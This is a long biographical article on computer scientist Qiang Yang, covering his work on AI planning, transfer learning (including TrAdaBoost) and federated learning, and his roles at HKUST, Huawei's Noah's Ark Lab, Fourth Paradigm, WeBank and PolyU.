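# Qiang Yang: a career in AI research and industry, from Maryland to Hong Kong

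## From astrophysics to AI planning: Peking University, Maryland and Canada, 1978–2001

Qiang Yang (杨强) is a computer scientist best known for his work on transfer learning and federated learning, two branches of machine learning. In transfer learning, a model uses what it learned from one task or dataset to learn another for which data are scarce. In federated learning, several data holders train a shared model by exchanging model updates or encrypted results, without sharing their raw data. Since April 2025 Yang has been Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer, director of the AI academy and half-time chair professor at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU), according to PolyU's *Prof. YANG Qiang*. Online biographies that still show him heading a department at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) are therefore out of date.

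Before he came to machine learning, Yang trained as an astrophysicist and then spent the late 1980s and much of the 1990s on AI planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal.

### Education and the change of field

Yang grew up in Beijing, entered Peking University in 1978 and took a bachelor's degree in astrophysics there in 1982. Online biographies say he went abroad through CUSPEA, the China-US Physics Examination and Application program. His universities' own pages do not mention it, though the dates fit. The physicist T. D. Lee of Columbia University conceived and ran the program. Lee told Physics Today (1988) that applicants in China could not yet sit the GRE or the TOEFL, the standard tests of academic ability and of English for American graduate schools. CUSPEA therefore set its own examinations in physics and English and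 sent interviewers to China. Hu (2025), in *On the Cusp*, counts 915 students whom it selected between 1979 and 1989 for doctoral study in 97 departments in the United States and Canada. *Dropout rate among Chinese physics PhD students seems high; community considers why*, in Physics Today, reports a high completion rate for CUSPEA students. Yang also completed his doctorate, but in a subject other than physics.

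In an interview with Chklovski (2018) in *The Essence of Happiness*, Yang recalled studying cosmology and solar physics as an undergraduate and going to the University of Maryland for a doctorate in the same area. "But then I discovered computers!" he said. The machines still ran on cards and paper tape, and he found them fascinating.

Yang earned two master's degrees at Maryland, but official sources disagree about their order. *Directors and Senior Management*, a page from China Mobile, the telecoms company on whose board Yang sits, lists astrophysics in 1985 and computer science in 1987. The Chinese half of HKUST's *A Biography of Qiang Yang* puts computer science first and astronomy second. China Mobile's order is more likely, since it matches Yang's account of arriving to study astrophysics and then leaving the field. The University of Maryland's *Three Alumni Honored at Ceremony* records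 his doctorate in computer science in 1989, under Dana Nau, with the thesis "Improving the Efficiency of Planning".

### Why planning is hard

A planning program starts with a description of the current state of the world, a goal describing the desired state, and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which change the state of the world. The program has to find a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end.

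The difficulty is the number of possible sequences. With 3 choices at each step, a 12-step plan has 3^12 = 531,441 candidate sequences, and every further step triples the count. If the job splits into three independent parts of 4 steps each, the program can search each part separately. Each part has 3^4 = 81 sequences, for a total of 243.

That comparison understates the size of the undivided search. If each part has its own 3 actions, a program that plans the whole job at once has 9 actions to choose from at every step, which gives 9^12, or about 282 billion, possible sequences. Richard Korf had worked out in 1987 that solving independent subgoals one at a time divides both the base and the exponent by the number of subgoals. Yang, Nau and Hendler (1992) started from this rule in *Merging Separately Generated Plans with Restricted Interactions*.

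Goals are rarely independent. Achieving one may undo another, or two plans may compete for the same machine. Early planners such as STRIPS (1971) worked on goals as if the order didn't matter, so they produced redundant actions and sometimes achieved the same goal again and again. Later planners left the order of two actions open until something forced a decision. This "least-commitment" strategy handled conflicts better but still took exponential time in most interesting cases.

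In *Improving the efficiency of planning*, Yang (1989) divided existing planning systems into two types. Domain-dependent planners were fast but relied on rules of thumb for one application, while domain-independent planners worked for any application but were mostly slow. Yang sought a middle ground. One part of the thesis set out conditions on a system's planning knowledge that provably improve efficiency and let the system process that knowledge before it starts solving problems. The other part defined restrictions on how goals may interact, independent of any particular application, that allow faster methods wherever they hold.

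### Merging separate plans

The second idea came from machining. A planner can easily work out how to make each of several holes in a metal part, but combining those plans into a good plan for the whole part is hard. Nau, Yang and Hendler (1988), in *Planning for multiple goals with limited interactions*, showed that finding the best combination is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. With one plan per goal and suitable restrictions, they could find it in time proportional to the square of the problem's size.

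The fuller 1992 paper explains the method with the example of a man who wants bread and milk. The bakery and the dairy are each a mile from his house and 1.5 miles from each other. A simple trip planner produces two round trips, 4 miles in total. Replacing the drive home from the first shop and the drive out to the second with a direct drive between them cuts the total to 3.5 miles.

Yang and colleagues allowed four kinds of interaction between plans. Several actions may merge into one that uses fewer resources; an action in one plan may have to come before an action in another; two plans may need the same action; or two different actions may have to happen at once, as when two robot hands lift one object. Given a list of these interactions, the first algorithm draws all the plans as a single graph, with an arrow from each action to whatever must follow it, and adds arrows for the new constraints.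 If the arrows form a loop, no combined plan exists. The procedure takes time of order n³ for n actions, so doubling the number of actions multiplies the work by about eight, which is much slower growth than that of a search.

This yields a plan that works but may be wasteful. To get the least wasteful plan, the paper adds two restrictions. First, the actions must sort into classes such that two actions can be merged if and only if they belong to the same class. Second, if any action in class A has to precede an action in class B, no action in class B may have to precede one in class A. The program can then merge everything within each class, and the result is provably the least wasteful plan obtainable from the ones it was given. The running time is still of order n³.

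Machining satisfies both restrictions because its operations have a natural order: holes are twist-drilled before they are bored. Drilling two holes of the same diameter in succession saves a change of cutting tool. The errand breaks the second restriction, because merging "home from the dairy" with "out to the bakery" rules out merging "home from the bakery" with "out to the dairy". Without that restriction, finding the optimal plan is NP-hard again. For such cases the paper offers a greedy method, which works forward from the start and at each point merges whichever available actions save the most. On the errand, this method finds the 3.5-mile trip.

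The problem is harder when each goal has several alternative plans, because the cheapest plan for a goal may not belong in the cheapest overall plan. For example, dropping food by parachute may be the cheapest way to deliver it, but if other equipment for the same site needs a plane that lands, sending the food on that plane may cost less overall. This version is also NP-hard, and the authors used a heuristic search that performed well in their experiments.

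The method's usefulness depends on the list of interactions, which someone has to supply. Ordinary descriptions of preconditions and effects are enough to detect some interactions, but identical and simultaneous actions require extra information about time. The authors also acknowledged a more basic limit. When one action destroys a condition that another needs, a general planner can sometimes insert a third action to restore it, but plan merging can only put the two in the right order. The method is therefore better suited to manufacturing, deliveries and database queries, where ordering the actions is often enough to repair a plan, than to planning in general.

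### Planning in outline first

Yang's other approach was abstraction, which means solving a simplified version of a problem and then filling in the details. For example, someone planning a journey from Toronto to Beijing picks the flights before working out how to reach the airport. Abstrips, a 1970s planner, ignored some of the preconditions of its actions to find an outline plan, then inserted actions to satisfy those preconditions.

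Yang and Tenenberg (1990), in *ABTWEAK*, brought the technique to least-commitment planners. They proved that their system has a "monotonic property", meaning that if a detailed solution exists, so does an outline solution with a similar structure. The planner can therefore discard much of the search space without losing solutions. Steven Woods, a student of Yang's at Waterloo, implemented the system for a 1991 master's thesis, and the *ABTWEAK Home Page* offered the software for distribution. Yang, Tenenberg and Woods (1996), in *On the implementation and evaluation of ABTWEAK*, presented it as a test bed for research and teaching. They also reported gains from protecting some of the outline's achievements during refinement and from steering the search towards more detailed levels. PolyU's *Professor YANG Qiang* states that Yang and his students developed "one of the first open-source software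 applications for hierarchical automated planning", which is presumably ABTWEAK.

Published models predicted that abstraction would speed up planning exponentially, but in experiments with Abstrips and AbTweak the gains appeared only where most outline plans led to a detailed plan. In other cases, abstraction sometimes made the planner slower. Bacchus and Yang set out to explain why in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*.

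In their model, each step of an outline leaves a gap to fill at the next level down. Filling a gap takes k new actions with b choices for each, so the planner searches about b^k sequences per gap. With b = 3, k = 4 and two levels, it searches 81 sequences to find a 4-step outline and 324 (4 × 81) to fill the four gaps. That makes 405 sequences for a finished plan of 16 steps, compared with 3^16, or about 43 million, for a direct search.

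This good case rests on two assumptions. The first is that the gaps do not affect each other. If two of them interact, the planner has to solve them together, and the search grows from 162 to 3^8 = 6,561. If all four interact, the advantage disappears. The second assumption is that the planner can refine a given outline to the next level. Bacchus and Yang gave this a probability p, which earlier models had in effect set to 1. When p is lower, the planner may try to refine an outline, hit a dead end, and have to go back up and start again with another.

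A hierarchy in which p equals 1 has the downward refinement property, which means that whenever a detailed solution exists, every outline leads to one. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) gives conditions that guarantee the property and that a program can check quickly. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a hierarchy that fails the check may still be good. Bacchus and Yang conceded that few practical hierarchies have the property, and in response they developed a program called Highpoint. It takes the hierarchy that Craig Knoblock's earlier system, Alpine, generates automatically and improves it with information from a testing phase. In their experiments, Highpoint's hierarchies performed significantly better than Alpine's.

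Knoblock, Tenenberg and Yang (1991), in *Characterizing abstraction hierarchies for planning*, formally defined Abstrips-style abstraction, whose value had been hard to judge without a formal definition. *Planning as refinement search* (Kambhampati, Knoblock and Yang, 1995) showed that many planners described in different vocabularies were versions of one general algorithm, so researchers could compare their design choices directly.

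Yang combined the two lines of work in his 1997 book, *Intelligent Planning: A Decomposition and Abstraction Based Approach*. In the chapter *Plan Merging*, Yang (1997) explains that splitting a problem makes planning more efficient but can leave redundant steps, which merging removes.

### Waterloo, Simon Fraser and the turn to data

Yang did most of this work in Canada. According to China Mobile, Yang was at the University of Waterloo from September 1989 to August 1995, as assistant and then tenured associate professor, and at Simon Fraser University from August 1995 to August 2001, as tenured associate professor and later full professor. At Simon Fraser, Yang also held an industrial research chair from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, Canada's federal funder for those fields. At least one online biography adds a stay at Microsoft Research Asia in 1999–2000, but the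 biographies from HKUST, PolyU and China Mobile don't mention it. A leave from Simon Fraser would explain the difference, but the stay is unconfirmed.

The students at Waterloo worked mostly on planning and related kinds of search. Woods stayed for a doctorate on using constraint satisfaction to work out what existing software does, which he finished in 1996. He wrote a book on the subject with Yang and Alex Quilici in 1997, and later became an engineering director at Google Canada. Eugene Fink went on to Carnegie Mellon University. Yang's HKUST page lists Fink's master's thesis under a title about "primary effects" in planning, but *Justified Plans and Ordered Hierarchies*, the thesis Fink submitted at Waterloo, is about abstraction.

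The subjects changed at Simon Fraser, as the thesis titles on the same page show. Several concern case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by retrieving and adapting the stored solution of a similar old one. This avoids the search required by planners of the kind Yang had been building, which work out each plan from scratch. But a store that keeps every case grows slow and repetitive, so it needs maintenance. Kirsti Racine wrote on maintaining case bases, Jun Zhu on rules for adding cases without losing the range of problems the system can solve, and Jing Wu on maintenance by clustering and information theory. Zhong Zhang's 1999 thesis dealt with adjusting feature weights, which determine how much each feature counts when the system looks for a similar case.

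Other students turned to web logs, the records a server keeps of the pages its visitors request. A program can learn from past requests to predict the next one and fetch that page in advance, which shortens the visitor's wait. Henry Zhang mined logs for such prediction models, and Ian Lee worked on pruning the rules that predict requests. These programs learned from recorded behaviour, whereas the planners had depended on people to write down every action and its effects. Yang continued with his newer subjects, data mining and case-based reasoning, after moving in 2001 to Hong Kong, where Hong Cheng wrote a master's thesis on mining case bases to recommend actions and Hui Wang wrote one on predicting events from web logs. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence elected Yang a Fellow in 2013, its citation named planning, data mining and case-based reasoning.

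## HKUST, transfer learning and Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, 2001–2018

Yang joined HKUST in August 2001 as an associate professor. By June 2012, according to China Mobile, he had also served as full professor and as associate head of the computer science department. Records disagree about when he left Simon Fraser University in Canada. *Directors, Supervisors and Senior Management*, a chapter of the draft listing document that the AI company Fourth Paradigm filed in Hong Kong in 2023, lists him there until August 2004. His own HKUST page, *Qiang Yang*, gives 2001 as the end of his years in Canada. Extended leave from Simon Fraser could explain the overlap, but neither source mentions any.

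### Two KDD Cup wins

Yang's early successes in Hong Kong include two wins in the KDD Cup, an annual contest in which teams compete to make the best predictions from the same data. The data-mining group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computer scientists, runs the contest.

In 2004 Yang coached a joint team from HKUST and the Chinese Academy of Sciences whose task was to find proteins homologous to a given protein, meaning that they evolved from the same ancestor. Homologous proteins usually have similar structures, so a known structure can serve as a template for predicting an unknown one, which is much quicker than working it out in the laboratory. Yang's teammates compare the task to a web search on their site, pFind Studio. The test had 150 query proteins, each with about 1,000 candidates, of which only a few were homologous. For each candidate the teams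 had 74 measures of its similarity to the query protein. Because these measures were relative to that query, Yang's team treated each query's candidates as a separate block.

According to HKUST's *ACM KDD CUP Data Mining Contest 2004* (2004), 59 teams took part, and the joint team came first on two criteria and tied for first overall with teams from New Zealand and the United States. pFind Studio lists the results on those two criteria only as honourable mentions, so the shared overall win is more certain than the two individual first places.

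The 2005 KDD Cup task was to sort 800,000 real search queries into 67 categories. Search queries are short and ambiguous, and the teams did not have the training data that such contests usually provide. *Query enrichment for web-query classification*, by Shen, Pan and colleagues, describes how Yang's team of HKUST students and postdoctoral researchers dealt with this. They ran each query through several search engines, used the results to add information about what it meant, and mapped the enriched query to the 67 categories. HKUST's *ACM KDDCUP 2005 Data Mining Contest* (2005) counts 37 submitted solutions. Yang's team won all three prizes, for precision, performance and creativity. Piatetsky-Shapiro (2005) noted in *KDD Cup 2005 Winners* that no team had won every category before.

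Yang was still working on planning. In the same year, ARMS, a system he built with Kangheng Wu and Yunfei Jiang, was co-champion in a competition on knowledge engineering for planning, according to *YANG Qiang*, a biography from HKUST's Guangzhou campus. ARMS learned its planning models instead of relying on hand-written ones.

### Transfer learning

Labelled examples are often scarce, because people have to label them by hand and old labels go out of date. For example, a program can estimate a phone's position inside a building from the strength of WiFi signals, but only after someone has walked round recording the signals at known spots. Signal strengths change over time and from one device to another, so the estimates get worse and someone has to measure again. Transfer learning is meant to get more use out of the old measurements.

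Transfer learning predates Yang's work on it. Researchers discussed it at a 1995 workshop called "Learning to Learn" and later pursued it under many names, including lifelong learning, inductive transfer and knowledge transfer. Sinno Jialin Pan and Yang brought this work under one set of definitions in *A Survey on Transfer Learning* (2010). Pan completed a doctorate under Yang that year.

The survey calls the setting a model has already learned from the source, and the new setting, where data are scarce, the target. Each has a domain and a task. A domain consists of a feature space X, which is the set of measurements or words used to describe examples, and a probability distribution P(X), which gives how often each kind of example occurs. A task consists of a set of labels Y and a function that predicts them, which one can write as P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the features.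 Transfer learning uses knowledge from the source to improve prediction in the target when at least one of these four components differs. The survey illustrates the differences with programs that sort documents into categories:

| What differs | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Features | X | The two sets of documents are in different languages |
| Distribution of examples | P(X) | The documents share a language but cover different topics |
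| Labels | Y | The source has two categories and the target has ten |
| Link between features and labels | P(Y\|X) | The same document is likelier to belong to a category in one set than in the other |

Pan and Yang also sorted the existing methods by what they carry over from source to target. Some reuse examples from the source, giving more weight to the relevant ones. Others represent the data in a way that suits both domains, share a model's parameters between tasks, or carry over relationships among the data.

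One result in Pan and Yang's survey concerns WiFi positioning in a building of 145.5 by 37.5 metres, with data from two time periods. A standard regression model was wrong by 6.52 metres on average. Pan and Yang had developed transfer component analysis with two colleagues to find a description of the signals that suits both periods, and it cut the error to 2.37 metres. But kernel principal component analysis, which the survey counts as a non-transfer method, reached 3.16 metres. Most of the improvement therefore came from describing the signals better, and a smaller part from transfer.

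### How TrAdaBoost works

Wenyuan Dai, Gui-Rong Xue and Yong Yu, then at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, wrote *Boosting for Transfer Learning* (2007) with Yang. Their algorithm, TrAdaBoost, reuses individual examples from an old domain, where many are labelled, to learn in a new domain with only a few labelled examples. Some of the old examples still fit the new domain and others are misleading, but nobody knows in advance which are which, so TrAdaBoost uses the few new examples to find out.

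TrAdaBoost extends AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997. AdaBoost trains a series of classifiers on the same data and combines their predictions by vote. After each round, it raises the weight of the examples that the latest classifier got wrong, so that the next one concentrates on them. TrAdaBoost does the same with examples from the new domain, but it lowers the weight of old examples that the classifier gets wrong, because they probably conflict with the new domain.

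With n old examples and N rounds, the procedure is as follows:

1. Scale all the weights so that they add up to 1, then train a classifier on the old and new examples together, with each example counting in proportion to its weight.
2. Measure the classifier's weighted error, ε, on the new examples only. It has to be below 1/2.
3. Multiply the weight of each new example that the classifier got wrong by (1 − ε)/ε, which is greater than 1.
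4. Multiply the weight of each old example that it got wrong by β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln n / N)), which is less than 1.
5. Leave the other weights alone and go back to step 1. After N rounds, let the classifiers from the second half of the run vote, with the more accurate ones counting for more.

With 8,000 old examples and 100 rounds, β is about 0.70. Before rescaling, an old example that five classifiers have misclassified keeps about 17% of its original weight, and one that ten have misclassified keeps 3%. If a classifier has an error of 20% on the new examples, the ones it misclassified count four times as much in the next round. The early classifiers do not vote because they were trained while the misleading old examples still carried a lot of weight.

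Dai and colleagues tested the algorithm on eight text-sorting tasks and one that separated edible from poisonous mushrooms. In one of the text tasks, the program had to tell texts about cars from texts about aviation. The old and new texts came from different subcategories, and 8,000 old texts were labelled but only about 80 new ones. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, got 13.1% of the test texts wrong when it learned from the new texts alone. Adding all the old texts without adjusting their weights raised the error to 19.2%. TrAdaBoost, using the same type of classifier, had an error of 9.6%.

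With this proportion of new data, TrAdaBoost had the lowest error on all nine tasks, though sometimes by a small margin. When distinguishing texts about organisations from texts about people, its error was 28.0%, compared with 28.5% for pooling the data.

The evidence for the algorithm comes mainly from the experiments, because the mathematical guarantees are weaker. One guarantee limits how far the average loss on the old data can exceed the loss on the single old example that fits best. For 8,000 old examples and 100 rounds, that limit is about 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too loose to be very useful.

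### Negative transfer

In the car and aviation task, the classifier did worse with the unadjusted old texts than without them. This is negative transfer, in which knowledge from the source reduces performance on the target. Pan and Yang considered it a crucial open problem. Most methods of the time assumed that source and target were related. Researchers had concentrated on what to transfer and how, and had done much less work on when to transfer.

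TrAdaBoost reduces the risk but does not remove it. Dai and colleagues gradually increased the share of new data in a task that separated texts about people from texts about places. With fewer than one new example for every ten old ones, TrAdaBoost beat a classifier that used only the new data. With more than one for every five, it did slightly worse, presumably because the new data were enough on their own and the old data mostly added noise. Under TrAdaBoost's reweighting rule, an old example that loses weight in the early rounds also never regains it relative to the new examples, even if it would help later classifiers.

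The original algorithm could use only one source at a time, so it was hard to make up for a poor choice of source. Yao and Doretto extended it to several sources, which improves the chance that at least one is closely related to the target. Pan and Yang suggested measuring how similar two domains or tasks are before transferring anything, and pointed out that researchers first needed to agree on what to measure.

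Transfer learning has since become routine through pretrained models. Developers train a large model once on a broad collection of text or images, then adapt it to a particular task with far fewer examples than they would need to train a model from scratch.

### Noah's Ark Lab

In June 2012 Yang joined Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, as founding head of its Noah's Ark Lab in Hong Kong. Huawei already had a research laboratory in the city, the HKUST-Huawei Joint Laboratory, opened in April 2009 to work on communications and networking. The new lab was for artificial intelligence and mining large datasets. *Job Opportunities at New Research Lab in Hong Kong* (2012), a recruitment notice from that May, lists research areas including machine learning, natural language processing, information retrieval, recommendation systems, social networks and AI for mobile data. Several were already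 thesis subjects for Yang's students at HKUST.

Noah's Ark Lab belongs to Huawei's main research organisation, the 2012 Laboratories. According to Huanqiu's *中国最神秘的研究基地* ("China's most mysterious research base"), the 2012 Laboratories are reportedly named after the disaster film *2012*. After seeing the film, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, thought that information would one day arrive like a flood and that Huawei needed to build its own "Noah's Ark" to survive. The article places Noah's Ark Lab in the Hong Kong Science Park and lists five departments: language and information retrieval, large-scale data mining, social media and mobile intelligence, human-computer interaction, and the theory of machine learning.

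Accounts from the time deal mostly with the lab's plans, so it is hard to establish what it produced under Yang. Yang predicted in Huawei's press release *Dr. Qiang YANG Honoured the 1st AAAI Fellowship among Chinese Scientists Worldwide* (2013) that the lab would play "a major role in innovative research" on AI and big data and strengthen Huawei's business in both, but the release names no product or finding. The lab attracted people who became prominent elsewhere. Dai was a principal scientist there, according to 4Paradigm's *Core Leadership*, and Yang's HKUST page lists Tianqi Chen, who later created the widely used machine-learning program XGBoost, as an intern at both HKUST and the lab.

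Sources also disagree about when Yang left. IEEE's biography, *Qiang Yang*, gives the term as 2012 to 2015, while HKUST(GZ) gives 2012 to 2014. China Mobile includes the phrase "From 2012 to November 2014" but names no employer. Huawei's press release shows only that Yang was still in charge in September 2013. *Directors, Supervisors and Senior Management* gives the most precise dates, placing Yang at Huawei from June 2012 to October 2014 and in two new positions from November. Yang therefore most likely left in late 2014.

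Noah's Ark Lab continued after Yang left. In October 2016, Huawei announced that it would give the University of California, Berkeley, US$1 million for basic AI research in partnership with the lab (Huawei, 2016). TechEdt (2025) reported the appointment of a new head as part of an effort to bring younger people into Huawei's AI division amid growing competition from other Chinese companies.

### Back at HKUST

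One of the two positions Yang took up in November 2014 was New Bright Professor of Engineering at HKUST, a donor-funded named professorship he held until October 2019. HKUST's *Two SENG Faculty Appointed to Named Professorships* describes an inauguration ceremony, evidently held in April 2016, well after the start date in the company filing. By then Yang was also working on smart cities and healthcare, including emergency alert systems for elderly people.

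Yang became chair professor, the most senior professorial rank in Hong Kong, in 2015, according to *Qiang YANG*, his HKUST department profile. He also became head of Computer Science and Engineering that year. PolyU dates his headship from 2015 to 2018, but the filing gives its end as December 2017. The next head started in January 2018, so the two end dates may be only a few days apart.

Yang was also the founding director of HKUST's Big Data Institute. HKUST's *New Faculty and Administrative Appointments* (2024) names Bo Li as the institute's director from May 2024. Yang left the HKUST faculty in 2023, and the university now lists him as professor emeritus.

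### Fourth Paradigm and WeChat

The other position that began in November 2014 was with Fourth Paradigm, also written 4Paradigm, a Beijing company that sells software for building and running AI systems. The company, PolyU and China Mobile all present Yang as a co-founder, and the IEEE biography calls him "the Founder". But the company's listing document states that his role was always meant to be advisory. It dates the company's establishment to 17 September 2014, when neither Yang nor Dai held any equity. Yang was chief science consultant from November 2014 to December 2017 and joined the board in November 2016. He also received a share incentive, which he held indirectly through a partnership. Yang joined within two months of the company's establishment, so "co-founder" is a fair description, but he did not run the company.

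Dai became Fourth Paradigm's chief executive in January 2015. He had been chief research and development architect at the search company Baidu, where he worked on its advertising system. He was still in Shanghai when the 2007 paper came out, and HKUST did not award him a doctorate until June 2020, more than five years after the company began. Biographies often get this order wrong by introducing him as Yang's former doctoral student. His thesis, on making machine learning easier to use, covered both transfer learning and AutoML, which automates the choices involved in building a model. Fourth Paradigm had already used AutoML in its first commercial product, in December 2014.

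Fourth Paradigm listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in September 2023. O'Melveny (2023), the underwriters' law firm, put the offering at up to HK$1.18 billion (about US$150 million). In January 2026 the company registered the new name Phancy Group in Hong Kong, and its shares began trading under the short name "PHANCY" on 20 January, according to iTiger's *Fourth Paradigm (06682) to Change Chinese Abbreviation to "Phancy Smart"* (2026). Phancy's stock exchange filing of 26 May, *Proposed Amendments to the Articles of Association* (2026), confirms the change and lists Dai as chairman and Yang as a non-executive director, a role with no part in day-to-day management.

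Phancy reported revenue of RMB7.135 billion for 2025, up 35.6% from the year before, in its *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*. Its AI platform generated 91.8% of that revenue. The company also made its first full-year profit on an adjusted basis, RMB6.3 million.

From 2015 to 2018 Yang was also chief technology adviser at WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. PolyU and Yang's HKUST page both list the post without describing what it involved. The biography in the Fourth Paradigm filing omits it.

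### Students

Yang's HKUST page lists several former students who later held senior jobs in industry. Among them is Dou Shen, the first-named member of the 2005 KDD Cup team, listed as an executive vice president of Baidu. HKUST's *IEEE (HK) Computational Intelligence Chapter PG Student Research Paper Competition* (2007) confirms that Yang supervised Shen's doctorate and records a first prize for a paper on classifying web queries, the subject of the 2005 contest.

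Weizhu Chen finished a doctorate in 2012 on modeling which search results people click. Yang's page lists Chen as a vice president at Microsoft and a co-inventor of LoRA, a method for adapting a large pretrained model to a new task by training only a small number of added parameters. Pan, who co-wrote the transfer learning survey, became a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and then at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

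Two of Yang's other doctoral students had also worked on the problem of scarce data. Qian Xu wrote a thesis on transferring knowledge between problems in bioinformatics, and Vincent Zheng wrote one on using sensors to recognise human behaviour when data is limited. Both later worked at WeBank, the online bank where Yang took up federated learning.

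## WeBank, federated learning and the move to PolyU, 2016–2026

WeBank is based in Shenzhen and became China's first digital bank when it received its licence in December 2014. Tencent, the company behind WeChat, owns 30% of it, according to WeBank's *Leading Digital Bank*.

### Director, officer or adviser

Sources disagree about Yang's position at WeBank. Yang and PolyU say Yang was chief AI officer from 2018 to 2025, and PolyU's *Welcome On Board* (2025) lists this as Yang's job before joining the university. China Mobile lists Yang as an independent director and then "Chief AI Advisor" between 2016 and 2025, but its *Annual Report 2025* changes the second title to "management consultants".

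WeBank appointed Yang as its Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer, evidently in the summer of 2018 (China Banking News, *WeBank Appoints Yang Qiang as Chief AI Officer*). WeBank (2019) used this title in English in May 2019, and a Chinese-language WeBank release from the same month used the Chinese equivalent, so "officer" was not a translation error. Yang also became chair of a laboratory for AI in finance that WeBank opened with Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen.

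The evidence for the other two titles is weaker. WeBank's *Annual Report 2016* says the board had four independent directors but doesn't name them. Shenzhen University's website calls Yang WeBank's chief AI adviser in Chinese and its chief AI officer in English, but both versions put someone else's biography under the title. Yang was most likely an independent director from 2016, became chief AI officer in 2018 and later moved to an advisory role.

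### Why a bank wanted federated learning

WeBank lends small sums to individuals and small businesses. By the end of 2016 it had paid out RMB198.7 billion through its main consumer loan, in amounts of about RMB8,000 each. Loans that small leave little money for checking each application by hand, so the bank depends on models that predict who will repay. Much of the data that would improve those predictions belongs to other organisations.

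In *FATE*, Fan describes a typical case from inside WeBank. The bank knows which borrowers fell behind on repayments. A partner company has other information about the same people but cannot reveal it, and it cannot build the model itself without the bank's repayment records. DigFin's *Tencent's WeBank applying "federated learning" in A.I* reports a pilot of this kind with a national centre for electronic invoices, which show how a business is trading. Chen Tianjian of WeBank's AI department said, "The invoice information is secret."

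Privacy law was making it harder to pool data. China's Cyber Security Law dates from 2017, and the European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in May 2018. In *Federated Machine Learning* (2019), Yang, Liu and colleagues argued that such laws threatened the usual arrangement, in which one company collects data, another cleans and combines them, and a third builds models to sell. Customers often did not know what those models would be used for. Commercial rivalry and bureaucracy also kept data separate, even between departments of the same company.

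### From phones to organisations

Google researchers introduced the term "federated learning". McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without uploading it. Their method works in rounds:

1. A server sends the current model to a random selection of phones.
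2. Each phone trains the model further on its own data.
3. Each phone sends back the changed model and keeps the data.
4. The server averages the models, counting each in proportion to the number of examples behind it, and starts the next round with the result.

The same arithmetic works for banks. Suppose two banks train a model with a single adjustable weight. One bank has 1,000 records and finds a weight of 0.2, and the other has 3,000 records and finds 0.6. The shared weight is (1,000 × 0.2 + 3,000 × 0.6)/4,000 = (200 + 1,800)/4,000 = 0.5. A plain average would be 0.4 and would give each of the smaller bank's records three times the influence of each of the larger bank's.

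If each bank takes only one training step per round, the weighted average exactly matches the result of one step on the combined records. Taking more steps between rounds loses that exact match but reduces communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with a standard method that combines updates after every step.

McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognise handwritten digits and then averaged them. The average performed badly when the models had started from different random points, but better than either model when they had started from the same one. This is why every round begins with a shared model.

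WeBank's *IJCAI 2019 in the Spotlight* claims that the idea of using federated machine learning to protect privacy "was coined by WeBank in China", but Yang's own paper from that year credits Google with the concept. Yang's group extended it from phones to organisations, which may hold different kinds of data as well as data on different people. Yang and colleagues also set the standard that a federated model should be nearly as accurate as one trained on all the data in one place.

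### Horizontal, vertical and transfer

The 2019 paper treats each organisation's data as a table with a row for each person and a column for each feature, such as income. It then distinguishes three forms of federated learning by what the tables have in common:

| Form | People (rows) | Features (columns) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Different | Same | Two banks in different regions |
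| Vertical | Same | Different | A bank and an online shop in one city |
| Federated transfer learning | Mostly different | Mostly different | A bank in China and an online shop in the United States |

The averaging example above is horizontal. Averaging does not work in the vertical case, because the two companies' models have different inputs. Yang and colleagues explain the alternative with a simple model that adds a score from the shop's data to a score from the bank's. Only the bank knows the outcome the model has to predict.

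The companies first compare encrypted customer IDs to find the customers they share, without revealing the others. For each shared customer, the model's error is the combined score minus the true outcome. To improve its half of the model, the shop has to multiply each error by its own figure for that customer and add up the results. But if it could see the errors, it might learn something about the bank's data.

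The solution is homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, together with a third party that holds the key. Suppose two shared customers have errors of −0.3 and 0.2, and the shop's figures for them are 2 and 1. Leaving out some refinements, the shop's update works like this:

1. The bank sends the shop the two errors in encrypted form.
2. The shop calculates 2 × (−0.3) + 1 × 0.2 = −0.4 without decrypting anything, so it cannot yet read the answer.
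3. It adds a random number, say 5, and sends the encrypted total to the third party.
4. The third party decrypts the total, sees only 4.6 and sends that back. The shop subtracts 5 and uses −0.4 to adjust its half of the model.

The shop cannot work out two separate errors from one total. With real data, this protection depends on having many more customers than features. The bank updates its half in the same way. For this model, the result is the same as training on the combined data, though some other models need approximations that reduce accuracy. The two companies must work together on every later prediction because each has only half the model.

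The security proof assumes that both companies follow the procedure and that the third party does not collude with either. Yang and colleagues suggest using a government authority or secure computer hardware as the third party. The proof is of little use to a company that cannot find a third party it trusts.

Federated transfer learning is for organisations with few customers in common. It uses those shared customers to learn how to describe both sets of data in the same terms, then makes predictions about customers that only one organisation has. This brought transfer learning, Yang's earlier subject, into federated learning. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) still uses the three-way division.

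### FATE and the IEEE standard

WeBank developed the software platform FATE (Federated AI Technology Enabler) in 2018. In 2019 it made FATE open source and donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit body that hosts shared software projects. FATE provides ready-made tools for matching customers, encrypting results and training models, so organisations do not have to write their own. FATE's publication list includes a 2021 description of the platform in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and papers on SecureBoost, a method for training decision trees on data from several holders.

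WeBank also led work on a standard at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that sets technical standards. The resulting guide, IEEE 3652.1, covers definitions, the types of federated learning and where each applies, ways to evaluate performance, and regulatory requirements. It recommends practices but does not require them.

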